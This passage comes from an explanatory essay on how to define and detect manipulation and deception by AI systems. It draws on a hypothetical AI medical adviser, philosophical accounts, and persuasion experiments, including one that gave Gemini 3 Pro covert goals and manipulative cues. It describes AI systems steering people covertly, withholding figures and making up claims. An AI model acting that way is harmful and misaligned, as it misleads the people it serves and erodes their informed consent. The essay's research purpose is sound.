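If the message raises her credence to 0.5, it is not deceptive, because she was 0.3 away from her semi-ideal credence and is now only 0.1 away. A message that raises it to 0.95 moves her in the right direction but too far. It is deceptive because it leaves her 0.35 away, further than when she started.

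For the general case, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a yes-or-no question, with a semi-ideal credence of *q* and an actual credence of *p*, the divergence from the semi-ideal credence is:

*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

For each answer, the formula divides the probability she would give it under semi-ideal conditions by the probability she actually gives it, then multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by the semi-ideal probability. The sum over all answers is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and in this example it grows without limit as she approaches certainty in either answer.

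| Her credence | Simple distance from 0.6 | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (before the message) | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

A message that takes her to 0.88 passes by simple distance, since 0.28 is less than 0.30, but fails by the Kullback-Leibler measure, since 0.25 is more than 0.19. The second measure penalises overconfidence more heavily. At 0.88 she puts the probability of not managing the stairs at only 0.12, but on reflection she would put it at 0.40. The two measures disagree about any message that takes her to between roughly 0.85 and 0.90. Swapping *p* and *q* in the formula also changes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and a message that takes her to 0.87 then passes instead of failing.

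No regulator is likely to pursue an adviser over a difference of a few hundredths. But someone has to decide how bad overconfidence is compared with excessive doubt, and the patient's reflection about the stairs doesn't determine that.

Someone also has to decide where a statement begins and ends. The adviser might start with the complications that keep some patients at home, which lowers the patient's credence to 0.2, and then explain how most patients recover, which raises it to 0.6. The opening is deceptive by itself, but the whole explanation isn't. Tarsney allows a statement to be any length, so the definition can be applied to either one. Judging whole conversations seems fairer, although the opening would still mislead a patient who stopped there.

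### Poor reasoning and helpful lies

Semi-ideal conditions give the patient better evidence, but they don't make her reason better. A patient who firmly believes in astrology might read every study of horoscopes and still believe in them. A doctor who gets her to agree to surgery by citing her horoscope would then have led her to a choice she would endorse under those conditions, so by Tarsney's definition he hasn't manipulated her. A bigger problem is that the definition can count a correct explanation as deceptive. If weeks of reading would leave her with a mistaken view of some risk, an adviser that explains the risk correctly moves her away from the belief she would endorse. Tarsney could reply that people who see all the evidence rarely end up worse informed. This is plausible for survival figures, but less so for subjects that attract a lot of propaganda.

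A lie can also lead to a choice the person would endorse. The doctor who told the benevolent lie about surgery hasn't manipulated his patient's choice, because she would choose surgery on reflection. He has deceived her about the risk of dying, so Tarsney's other definition covers the lie. But neither definition applies to a doctor who uses guilt or charm to get the same patient to sign, as long as she forms no worse beliefs. Massimo Renzo would say she made the right choice for the wrong reason.

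Tarsney leaves out such cases on purpose. He contrasts his view with Zachary Kenton and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which includes bypassing someone's rational deliberation. A person might accept advice without deliberating because the adviser has proved trustworthy, and Tarsney sees nothing wrong with that if the advice leads where she would want to go. This is reasonable for a navigation app but less satisfactory for surgery, where the patient's agreement is supposed to give the surgeon permission. On Faden and Beauchamp's theory, the patient has to authorize the operation herself, so it isn't enough that she would have authorized it after a month of reading.

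### Objections to ideal advisers

Tarsney drew on ideal-adviser theories in ethics, which explain what a person should do by what an idealised version of her would advise. Related theories explain what is good for her in the same way. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) traces how philosophers arrived at these related theories. The simplest view is that whatever you want is good for you, but you may want a drug because you don't know what it will do to you. A second view is that what is good for you is what you would want if you were fully informed. But a fully informed version of an uneducated labourer would have discovered the joy of proving theorems and might want to spend the day proving one, which would do the labourer little good. Peter Railton's solution was to ask what the informed version would want the actual person to want.

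Connie Rosati and David Sobel argued in the mid-1990s that a fully informed adviser could not exist. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the whole approach unworkable. As Shemmer explains the argument, full information includes knowing how events feel to people who lead very different lives. To compare those lives, the adviser would have to take conflicting points of view at once.

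Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, illustrates the problem with someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Normally, only someone with the matching personality can appreciate either life. An adviser who could take on both personalities would have no settled personality from which to prefer one life to the other. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He adds that her argument works only against theories that require literally all the information, and that Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

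Those conditions are close to Tarsney's, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to his account. It still applies in part, because what it is like to live with one lung is relevant to the patient's choice, and she can't learn all of that from records.

Rosati also argued that a person might not care what her idealised self wants. If someone hates chocolate, the fact that an imaginary version of her loves it gives her no reason to order a chocolate pie. Similarly, the patient might say that a woman who has spent two months reading about lung cancer is no longer her. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals about who to become already help motivate her, so she can have reason to listen to someone she isn't yet. According to Shemmer, Rosati accepts that the informed self can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person want a better view. A patient who asked for more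 information because she wanted to decide well has such a concern.

Shemmer worries that the adviser needs some standard for giving advice. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we learn about John's goals but not about what is good for the neighbour. Likewise, an informed self might want things for the actual person that serve only the informed self's interests. After two months of reading, the semi-ideal patient might be fascinated by cancer research and want her actual self to join a trial. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, so a theory that defines a person's good by what such an adviser wants would be circular. Because Tarsney is defining manipulation, not well-being, he could tell the semi-ideal patient to consider only the actual patient's interests, as she understands them, without circularity.

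David Enoch asks why anyone who rejects an independent standard should idealise a person's attitudes at all. Replacing a watch's flat battery makes sense because the watch is supposed to track the actual time. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if a person's own attitudes settle what is good for her, it is unclear why her better-informed attitudes should have more authority than the ones she has. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information gives her a truer idea of what she is choosing. Someone testing which flavour of ice cream she prefers can clean her palate between samples without assuming that one flavour is objectively better. Enoch disputes this answer in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but it seems good enough for Tarsney's purpose. A patient who has seen only the survival figures has a poorer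 grasp of her options than one who has seen both sets, whether or not value depends on her attitudes.

### Different routes to different answers

Reflection may also have no single result, which would be more damaging. The patient has to take in the information in some order. If she spends her first week with the families of people who died after surgery, she may read the rest differently than if she had begun with people who are well ten years later. Suppose her credence about the stairs would end up at 0.5 by one route and 0.7 by the other. The message that takes her from 0.3 to 0.88 is then deceptive if the standard is 0.5 and acceptable if it is 0.7. Both measures of distance give these results, so choosing a better formula won't help.

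Sobel's ice cream test partly corrects for order effects by varying the order in which people taste the flavours. Researchers could do the same with the order of a patient's reading, using many patients similar to her. This would show how much the order matters, but the researchers would have a spread of results for patients like her without knowing which result is hers.

Order is only one of many things that could vary. She might reflect alone or with her family, calmly or with the danger vividly in mind, for a month or for a year. She could choose the method herself, but she might choose differently before reflecting than afterwards, and we would need a reason to prefer one choice. We also can't pick whichever method gives the right answer, since the point was to do without an independent right answer. Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that theories based on idealised attitudes face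 a version of the problem that reason often fails to single out one option. Some philosophers had thought that only believers in objective values faced this problem.

A defender can say that, for many questions, different ways of deliberating lead to the same result. However a patient deliberates about surgery, she will almost certainly learn how many patients die during it or soon after. When sensible ways of deliberating lead to different results, we could call a statement deceptive or manipulative only if it leads her away from all of those results. This makes the definition vague in borderline cases, as most useful definitions are, and someone still has to say which ways of deliberating are sensible.

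The cautious version works well for survival figures but badly for priorities. Some sensible ways of reflecting might lead the patient to care most about the coming year, and others to care most about the next five years. If so, an adviser could push her towards either priority without counting as manipulative, even if it chose the one that suited the hospital.

### Measuring what people would endorse

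In principle, an evaluator could test an AI system directly by recording what people believe and choose before reading its output, what they believe and choose afterward, and what they endorse under the best available approximation of semi-ideal conditions. The evaluator would have to repeat this for many people and many questions. Tarsney estimates that testing a single model would take at least thousands of hours of work. Because anyone with a base model can cheaply train new variants of it, he concedes that such testing is "not remotely realistic to do at scale".

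His alternative is to automate most of the work. Developers would train what he calls defensive systems, which check other systems' statements and add the context readers need. During training, developers would reward a defensive system for comments that change people's beliefs and choices in the way that sustained inquiry has been observed to. Gathering the data would be expensive, but developers would need to do it only once for each generation of AI. He also proposes that AI-generated content carry a record of the model that produced it, the prompt, and the full unedited output, so that readers could see whether someone had asked the system to mislead them.

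This makes the proposal more practical, but it doesn't remove the earlier difficulties. The people who arrange the sustained inquiry decide what is relevant and in what order participants see it. A defensive system would learn the results of those decisions and apply them to everyone who reads its comments.

### Approval after the event

It would be much easier to ask the patient afterwards whether she is happy with her decision. Her answer is useful, particularly if she is unhappy, but it can't show whether anyone manipulated her.

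She may approve only because she still doesn't know what the adviser left out. A patient who chose radiation without hearing the five-year figures has no reason to regret her choice until someone shows her those figures. Her answer may also reflect how things turned out. Patients who die during surgery or soon after can't tell anyone they regret it, and many survivors will be glad they took the risk. Someone who decided carefully and was unlucky may wish she had chosen differently.

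Even without ignorance or luck, approval would fail as a definition, because successful manipulation can produce it. Beth, whom psychologists brainwashed into becoming a tireless scholar, will be pleased with the result. The patient whose adviser changed her priorities with months of stories will approve of the surgery, and perhaps of the stories too. The more thoroughly an influence changes what someone cares about, the more likely she is to approve of it. Good teaching has the same effect, since people who have learned to enjoy opera are usually glad they did, so approval can't distinguish teaching from manipulation.

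*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on AI alignment, raises a similar problem for systems that learn from people's judgements about which kinds of interaction are good. If such a system can gradually shift those judgements, they give little protection against it. The essay also describes comparing a person's conclusions with those of an imagined copy who has unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, and presents this as worth considering, though with reservations.

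Tarsney's test is better than asking for approval, because information and time would undo many kinds of manipulation. Information would show the patient the deaths that the survival figures left implicit, and time would let a passing fear subside. But they might not undo the effect of months of stories. If we give her all the evidence now, she will weigh it with her new priorities and endorse surgery. We could instead consider what she would have endorsed with the same evidence before she met the adviser, which might have been radiation. But if we always prefer the earlier self's judgment, we will disregard anything important a person has since learned about what she values.

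An experiment could at least show whether reflection removes the adviser's influence. Researchers could randomly assign patients to hear the adviser's stories or not, then give both groups the same information and the same amount of time to think. If the groups still wanted different things, then what patients endorsed on reflection would depend partly on whether they had heard the stories.

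## Can outward behaviour show that an AI system has manipulated someone?

Finding out what patients would endorse after weeks of reading is slow and expensive. A hospital checking its AI adviser is more likely to have transcripts of the conversations and a record of what each patient chose. Several researchers have therefore looked for a behavioural criterion, a test that uses only observable facts such as what a system says and what people then say or do. Such a test would not require anyone to settle whether AI systems have intentions or to reconstruct a patient's reasoning. The proposed criteria all identify something that often accompanies manipulation, but each misses some manipulation or classifies influences that seem innocent as manipulative.

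### Saying only true things

An evaluator can check the adviser's statements against the medical literature, but the survival frame passes this check because every figure in it is true. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give a simpler example in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, where someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes.

A false statement isn't always manipulative either, since the adviser may just have got a figure wrong. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021) separates deception from error by asking whether the listener's response benefits the system, for instance by raising the score that its training rewards. The paper also counts withholding information as a possible form of deception, because people expect an AI system to cooperate with them. That could cover an adviser that leaves out the five-year figures,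 but it would hardly cover one that gives all the figures and dwells on those that favour surgery.

### Going unnoticed

Carroll and colleagues discuss covertness, which depends on how unaware a person is of the specific ways a system is trying to change her. An evaluator could ask patients what they noticed, but people may be wrong about how a system works, and even its designers may not fully understand it. Asking someone whether a system changed her mind may also prompt her to say yes.

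Accurate answers wouldn't settle whether a system had manipulated someone. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation, but make an exception for guilt trips, which people often notice. The criterion is also too broad. Few people know how a recommendation system decides what to show them, so nearly all its recommendations are covert, including the good ones.

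### Acting as if it had something to gain

In the first version of their paper, Carroll and colleagues define a system as manipulating a person if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change them, and does so intentionally and covertly. The definition depends on what the system is trying to achieve as well as on covertness.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it earns more reward in training. A video service that learns to maximise viewing time might steer a user into a ten-part series, because people who start a series feel they ought to finish it. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If a path runs from the system's actions through the user's state of mind to the system's reward, the system has an incentive to change the user's state of mind.

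"Intentionally" also gets a behavioural meaning here. A system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, whatever is going on inside it. Even a lookup table, which is just a fixed list of responses to situations, could qualify. The phrase "as if" is there to cover systems that have had no training and so have no real incentives. Carroll and colleagues apply the definition to several cases, all involving covert influence:

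| System | Is it manipulative? |
|---|---|
| A language model learns from human approval and influences users in many situations to approve more | Yes |
| An untrained recommender with random settings happens to keep users engaged in many situations | Yes |
| A lookup table happens to influence one person in one situation and otherwise acts at random | Probably not |
| A system plans to influence people who turn out not to be susceptible | Yes, but only as an attempt |

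Carroll and colleagues point out a serious flaw in their own definition. For any behaviour, one can define an objective that awards 1 for that behaviour and 0 for everything else, and a system that behaves this way acts as if it were pursuing that objective. So any system that influences people acts as if it had an incentive to influence them in exactly the way it does. One remedy is to consider only objectives that describe the behaviour compactly. The lookup table with a single victim then probably falls outside the definition, because an objective that picked out that one occasion would be about as complicated as the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

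The remedy works better for identifying a pattern than for deciding what happened to one person. Suppose the hospital's records show that the adviser gives only survival figures to patients who lean towards radiation, and both survival and mortality figures to everyone else. The goals "get signatures for surgery" and "reassure people who are afraid of surgery" both describe this compactly. The hospital could retrain the adviser, rewarding it when patients choose radiation, and see whether it starts giving people only mortality figures. If it did, the first description would be more plausible. That would be good evidence about the adviser, but a particular patient might have chosen surgery anyway.

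Some innocent systems also seem to meet the definition. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn more. It earns its reward by changing what students believe, and the students may not know how it chooses the exercises. Carroll and colleagues could reply that the students agreed to be taught, and that someone who knows about an influence and "meaningfully assents" to it is being persuaded rather than manipulated. But deciding whether assent is meaningful requires an account of valid consent, which a behavioural criterion was supposed to make unnecessary. Later versions of the paper keep the discussion of incentives, intent, covertness and harm but drop the one-sentence definition.

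### Using a listed tactic

A list of tactics is easier to apply to a transcript. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, group the ways in which AI systems persuade under six mechanisms:

- **Trust and rapport**, for example through politeness or flattery.
- **Anthropomorphism**, or seeming human, for example by saying "I" or simulating emotion.
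- **Personalisation**, such as adapting to a user's views or psychological profile.
- **Deception and lack of transparency**, including false claims of expertise.
- **Manipulative strategies**, such as fearmongering, gaslighting and threats.
- **Alteration of the choice environment**, for example with defaults, framing or cherry-picked facts.

Many items on this list are harmless in themselves. A good doctor is polite and adapts an explanation to the patient, and El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation. They define a manipulative output separately from the list, as one that is likely to shape or reinforce what people think, want or do by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Because the definition requires only likely effects, an evaluator can judge an output without examining a particular reader, but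 still has to know what degraded decision-making is.

An AI system's words alone often don't show whether it has manipulated someone. "You promised your children you would fight this" could be a guilt trip or a reminder the patient had asked for. Even a sound argument can fail as rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues say that using technical language the audience can't understand comes closer to manipulation disguised as rational persuasion, so a paragraph that informs a physician could manipulate a patient.

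A list can also miss manipulation, and El-Sayed and colleagues call theirs incomplete. An adviser could change a patient's priorities with months of true stories, none of which looks manipulative by itself. The selection is unfair, but an evaluator can see that only by knowing which stories the adviser left out. El-Sayed and colleagues also acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client about his body in the same conversation.

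More recent work still uses lists, but usually with a definition that mentions reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on El-Sayed and colleagues' framework and defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) classifies tactics by whether they work through emotions, social norms or attention, and does not require a manipulative act to have every feature in its taxonomy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that reveals manipulative tactics to users, and describes manipulation as often covert or as bypassing "deliberative scrutiny".

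*CogManip* (2026) also uses evidence beyond outward behaviour. Some of its rules for detecting 15 strategies compare a model's statements with the private reasoning it writes beforehand. A false statistic counts as fabrication if that reasoning contains no solid evidence or source for it. "Doubling down" requires both a refusal to admit a weakness and a plan not to compromise. Two advisers could therefore give a patient the same stubborn answer and receive different verdicts. This improves on reading the answer alone, provided that the written reasoning is a fair guide to how the model chose its words.

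### Changing beliefs a lot

The size of a change in belief is also a poor criterion for manipulation. A patient who thinks that half of all patients die during lung surgery should change her mind a great deal when she learns that the figure is 10%. And an adviser can manipulate a patient without changing her beliefs, for example by distracting her when she is about to ask what happens after five years.

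The size of a change also depends on the comparison. If we compare a person with how she was before the conversation and treat any significant change as harmful, learning something counts as harm. Carroll and colleagues prefer to ask how she would have changed without the system. But for a recommender, "without the system" could mean random recommendations, the newest items first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. For the patient, it could mean a leaflet, a hurried junior doctor or no advice. Experimenters who measure belief change have to choose one of these comparisons, and the result measures influence, which may or may not be manipulation.

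### A definition that mentions deliberation

The definition that Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2021 is older than most of these tests, but it already included the target's reasoning. A language system's communication is manipulative, they say, if a person takes something from it and responds in a way that benefits the system, for at least one of these reasons:

- The communication bypassed her rational deliberation.
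- She adopted a faulty mental state.
- She is under pressure because the system will impose some cost on her if she doesn't do what it says.

The first part is fairly easy to check. Developers often know a system's objective and can work out whether the person's response served it, without deciding whether the system intended anything. The benefit requirement is meant to separate manipulation that the objective encourages from accidents. Suppose an AI adviser is rewarded when patients sign consent forms for surgery, but its clumsy wording frightens a patient into choosing radiation. Under this definition, the adviser has made an error but has not manipulated her, though her reasoning may be as bad as if it had.

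The three reasons come from the bypassing, trickery and pressure accounts, so the combined definition covers most of what those accounts cover, including their doubtful cases. Kenton and colleagues concede that it may include pictures of the dangers of smoking, moving stories, and jokes that briefly make the listener believe something false. For safety, they would rather know about such cases than overlook them. This makes sense for an alarm that prompts an investigation, but less sense for a rule that forbids whatever it detects. Tarsney objects that the definition can also count good advice as manipulation when people accept it on trust. Applying the word "faulty" also requires a standard of good deliberation.

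### Explanation looks like manipulation

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong doubts that any definition can cleanly separate manipulation from explanation. A well-meaning system explaining something important to a person who knows far less will simplify, leave out irrelevant details and some arguably relevant ones, emphasise whatever helps the person understand, and play down whatever would confuse them. A skilled manipulator does the same. A rule against lying doesn't help, because the order of the facts can mislead even if every fact is true and nothing is missing.

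The explainer seems to differ from the manipulator in that you end up understanding the situation better. Armstrong thinks this is hard to measure and that rewarding it creates a further problem. A system rewarded when people understand has a reason to aim at a particular state of mind in them, which is what people feared a manipulator would do, though the system's purpose would be better.

Critics reply that teachers measure understanding all the time. The hospital could ask the patient to explain the figures in her own words or apply them to a new case. Teachers also try to change what their students think, and few people would call that manipulation. Armstrong responds that some groups, especially religious ones, regard secular education as indoctrination, so we rely on our own values when we disagree with them. That seems right about education as a whole, but it is less of a problem for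 survival figures, where people with very different values can agree on whether a patient has understood.

But even real understanding isn't enough. One critic imagines someone who expects a benefit of 1 from option A and 2 from option B. She overestimates both but ranks them correctly. Someone else then shows her a lot of true evidence about B and none about A.

| | Option A | Option B | What she chooses | What she gets |
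|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1/2 | 2/3 | | |
| Her estimate before the evidence | 1 | 2 | B | 2/3 |
| Her estimate after the evidence | 1 | 2/3 | A | 1/2 |

Her estimate of B is now correct, and her estimate of A is no worse than before. The sum of her errors has fallen from 11/6 to 1/2, yet she switches to the worse option and loses 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

It is natural to call this manipulation if someone chose the evidence to make her switch, but it was bad luck if they had evidence only about B and were trying to help. The conversation could be the same in both cases. Tarsney's account would classify the evidence as manipulative whatever the motive, because she would regard A as the worse choice if she had all the evidence. But to apply his account, an evaluator would need to know what she thought of A beforehand and what she would conclude if she knew more, and the transcript may contain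 neither.

Another reply to Armstrong points out that he shows only that naive attempts at a definition fail, not that every attempt must. There might be a definition too complicated for us to grasp, or we might be using one word for several different things. Armstrong himself thinks explanation really differs from extreme manipulation, even if there is no boundary between them, so banning certain extreme practices may still help.

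### What choices reveal about values and reasoning

Another difficulty is that even an evaluator who could observe everything a person did would need to know what she values to tell whether she had learned something or the adviser had exploited a bias. Suppose a patient was going to choose radiation but chooses surgery after talking to the adviser. The switch raises her chance of being alive in five years from 22% to 34%, but lowers her chance of surviving the coming year from 77% to 68%. If she cares most about being alive in five years, we might say that she learned something. If she cares most about the coming year, we might say that the adviser exploited a bias. It is natural to try to work out what she values from her choices.

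Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choices alone can't settle this. They model a person as a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into choices. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce her choices. They assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so more observation wouldn't help.

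For any set of values, however strange, there is a planner that fits. It can simply ignore the values and output her actual choices. Consider a patient who chooses surgery when she sees survival figures and radiation when she sees the numbers who die. Here are three pairs of values and reasoning that fit her choices equally well:

| Pair | Values after survival figures | Values after death figures | How she reasons |
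|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Surgery 0, radiation 0 | Surgery 0, radiation 0 | She ignores her values and follows a fixed habit |
| Perfectly rational | Surgery 1, radiation 0 | Surgery 0, radiation 1 | She picks the option with the highest value |
| Perfectly irrational | Surgery −1, radiation 0 | Surgery 0, radiation −1 | She picks the option with the lowest value |

Under the first pair, she wants nothing. Under the second, she has no bias, because she wants surgery after one wording and radiation after the other. Under the third, she wants the opposite of what she chooses and always gets it wrong. These descriptions are implausible, but her choices don't rule them out. Her choices also fit more plausible descriptions. She may care most about the next five years and be misled by the death figures, or care most about the coming year and be misled by the survival figures.

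Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help choose between the pairs that fit a person's choices. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate all the person's choices, so it can't be much simpler than a description of those choices. Each of the three strange pairs is such a description plus a short instruction, so all three are close to the simplest possible.

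A realistic account of the person is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic account has to include the size of that effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposites. If we reverse all the person's values and have them seek the worst outcome by those reversed values, we get the same choices from a program of about the same length.

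These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer was very short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is longer, but they don't prove it. They also find that measures of complexity that include a program's running time don't solve the problem.

The theorem matters for manipulation because a system that learns from people's choices can mistake its own influence for their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. They suggest that a system overrides a person's values when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves those values badly. By that definition, the adviser overrode the patient's values if she cares most about the coming year, since the switch left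 her nine percentage points worse off over that period, but not if she cares most about the next five years. The definition can therefore be applied only after someone has settled what she values. It also has no neutral baseline, so a system that merely fails to make a person perfectly rational counts as overriding her values.

### How to narrow the options

People judge each other's values and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to value and what counts as reasonable behaviour. One example is invariance, the principle that wording shouldn't change a preference, though we can't tell from it which of the patient's two choices is the mistake.

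Asking the person what she cares about is a good next step, but her answer is also behaviour. Treating it as evidence of her values assumes that she is sincere and knows her own mind. That assumption is usually sensible, but it is least safe when the adviser may have influenced her answer. Some critics also doubt that people have fixed values separate from their way of reasoning. If people don't, there may be no correct pair of values and way of reasoning to find, though we would still want to know whether an adviser had taken advantage of someone.

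Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and only four tens could beat it. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice decides to call his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. Either of these opposite motives would lead her to make the same call.

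If Alice were a computer program, we could find out what she wanted by reading her code, as long as the labels in it meant what they seemed to mean. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. With a human being, we would have to work out what patterns in the brain stand for, which is far harder.

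The hospital can inspect its adviser much more closely than it can inspect its patients. It might discover that the adviser chose the survival figures because it predicted they would get the patient to sign. That would be a strong reason to stop using the adviser, but the hospital would still have to ask whether the patient had considered the deaths during surgery and would have signed anyway.

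## What have experiments on AI influence measured?

A transcript shows what an AI adviser wrote, but not what the patient would have decided without it. Researchers can find that out, at least for groups, by randomly assigning people to talk to a system or not. More than 100,000 people have taken part in such experiments. The results show how much AI systems can change what people believe and do, but it is much harder to tell from them how much of that change was manipulation.

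### Counting cues and changed minds

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation separately from its results. They gave 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India each a question about public policy, finance or health. Some considered whether the police should use live facial recognition, and others divided a sum of money between a steady fund and a risky one. The health group chose between two sleep supplements. One tablet worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the other took over an hour and had few side effects. A sensible person could prefer either, as with surgery and radiation.

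Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. For half of these people, the model was also instructed to use particular manipulative cues (listed tactics such as appeals to guilt or false urgency). The other half talked to a model with the same goal but no such cues, and with instructions not to deceive anyone or make things up. Afterwards everyone gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. Participants learned at the end that the supplements, funds and campaign groups were invented.

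Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when the model had only the covert goal. The outcomes were much closer together:

| Share of participants who | AI told to use cues | AI given only a goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
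| moved further the same way | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| donated bonus money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Finance:** changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| moved further the same way | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| invested bonus money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| **Health:** changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| moved further the same way | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| spent bonus money on a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

"Changed sides" covers people who started opposed to the system's goal and crossed the midpoint of the scale. "Moved further" covers people who started neutral or in agreement and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

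On policy, both versions of the AI changed more minds than the cards did. One version used cues more than three times as often as the other, but the two did not differ significantly on any policy outcome. In finance, more people moved further when the model was instructed to use cues, and in health those instructions improved both belief results. Without them, the health model was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. Participants found the health model repetitive and not very knowledgeable, and the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, may have been unusually convincing. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell whether cues explain the differences in finance and health.

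They also examined each cue separately. People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned some group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. The model may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't show that frightening people backfires. The researchers also made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The cue counts are uncertain too, because the model that did the counting was right about 95% of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of deliberately difficult ones.

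The study counted cues in the influencer's words and measured how much people's beliefs changed. It didn't measure what happened to their reasoning, which is central to its definition of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome "persuasive efficacy", since a person who changed her mind may have been responding to a good argument. The experiment also had no honest adviser for comparison, because the cards were one-sided and both versions of the AI had a hidden goal. An AI that openly set out both sides would have been a more useful baseline for judging how much of the change in belief depended on steering.

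### Persuading with many facts

Much larger experiments have measured persuasion without isolating manipulation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The models used eight approaches, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people's views by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a model told simply to be as persuasive as it could. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

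Approaches that produced more checkable claims generally persuaded more people, but the extra claims were often less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised information. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that a model starts making claims up when it runs out of good evidence.

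The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts. That test was fairly weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage after controlling for the total number of claims.

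In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They found that a conversation with an AI that argued for one candidate typically moved voters more than video advertisements do. According to PsyPost, the models were less than half as persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that models made inaccurate claims even when told to stay truthful.

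Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI systems with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the AI systems still moved people's views 4.6 points further. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

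### Are these reasons?

These results look reassuring if rational persuasion means giving people reasons and evidence to assess, because the most persuasive systems then did roughly what a good teacher does. Ethan Porter, a political communication researcher not involved in the research, told Scientific American that the results show people do not reject facts just because those facts conflict with their beliefs.

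A conversation can contain a lot of evidence that the listener never assesses. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three ways that making more claims might persuade people. Each claim might add a little weight to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without assessing the claims themselves.

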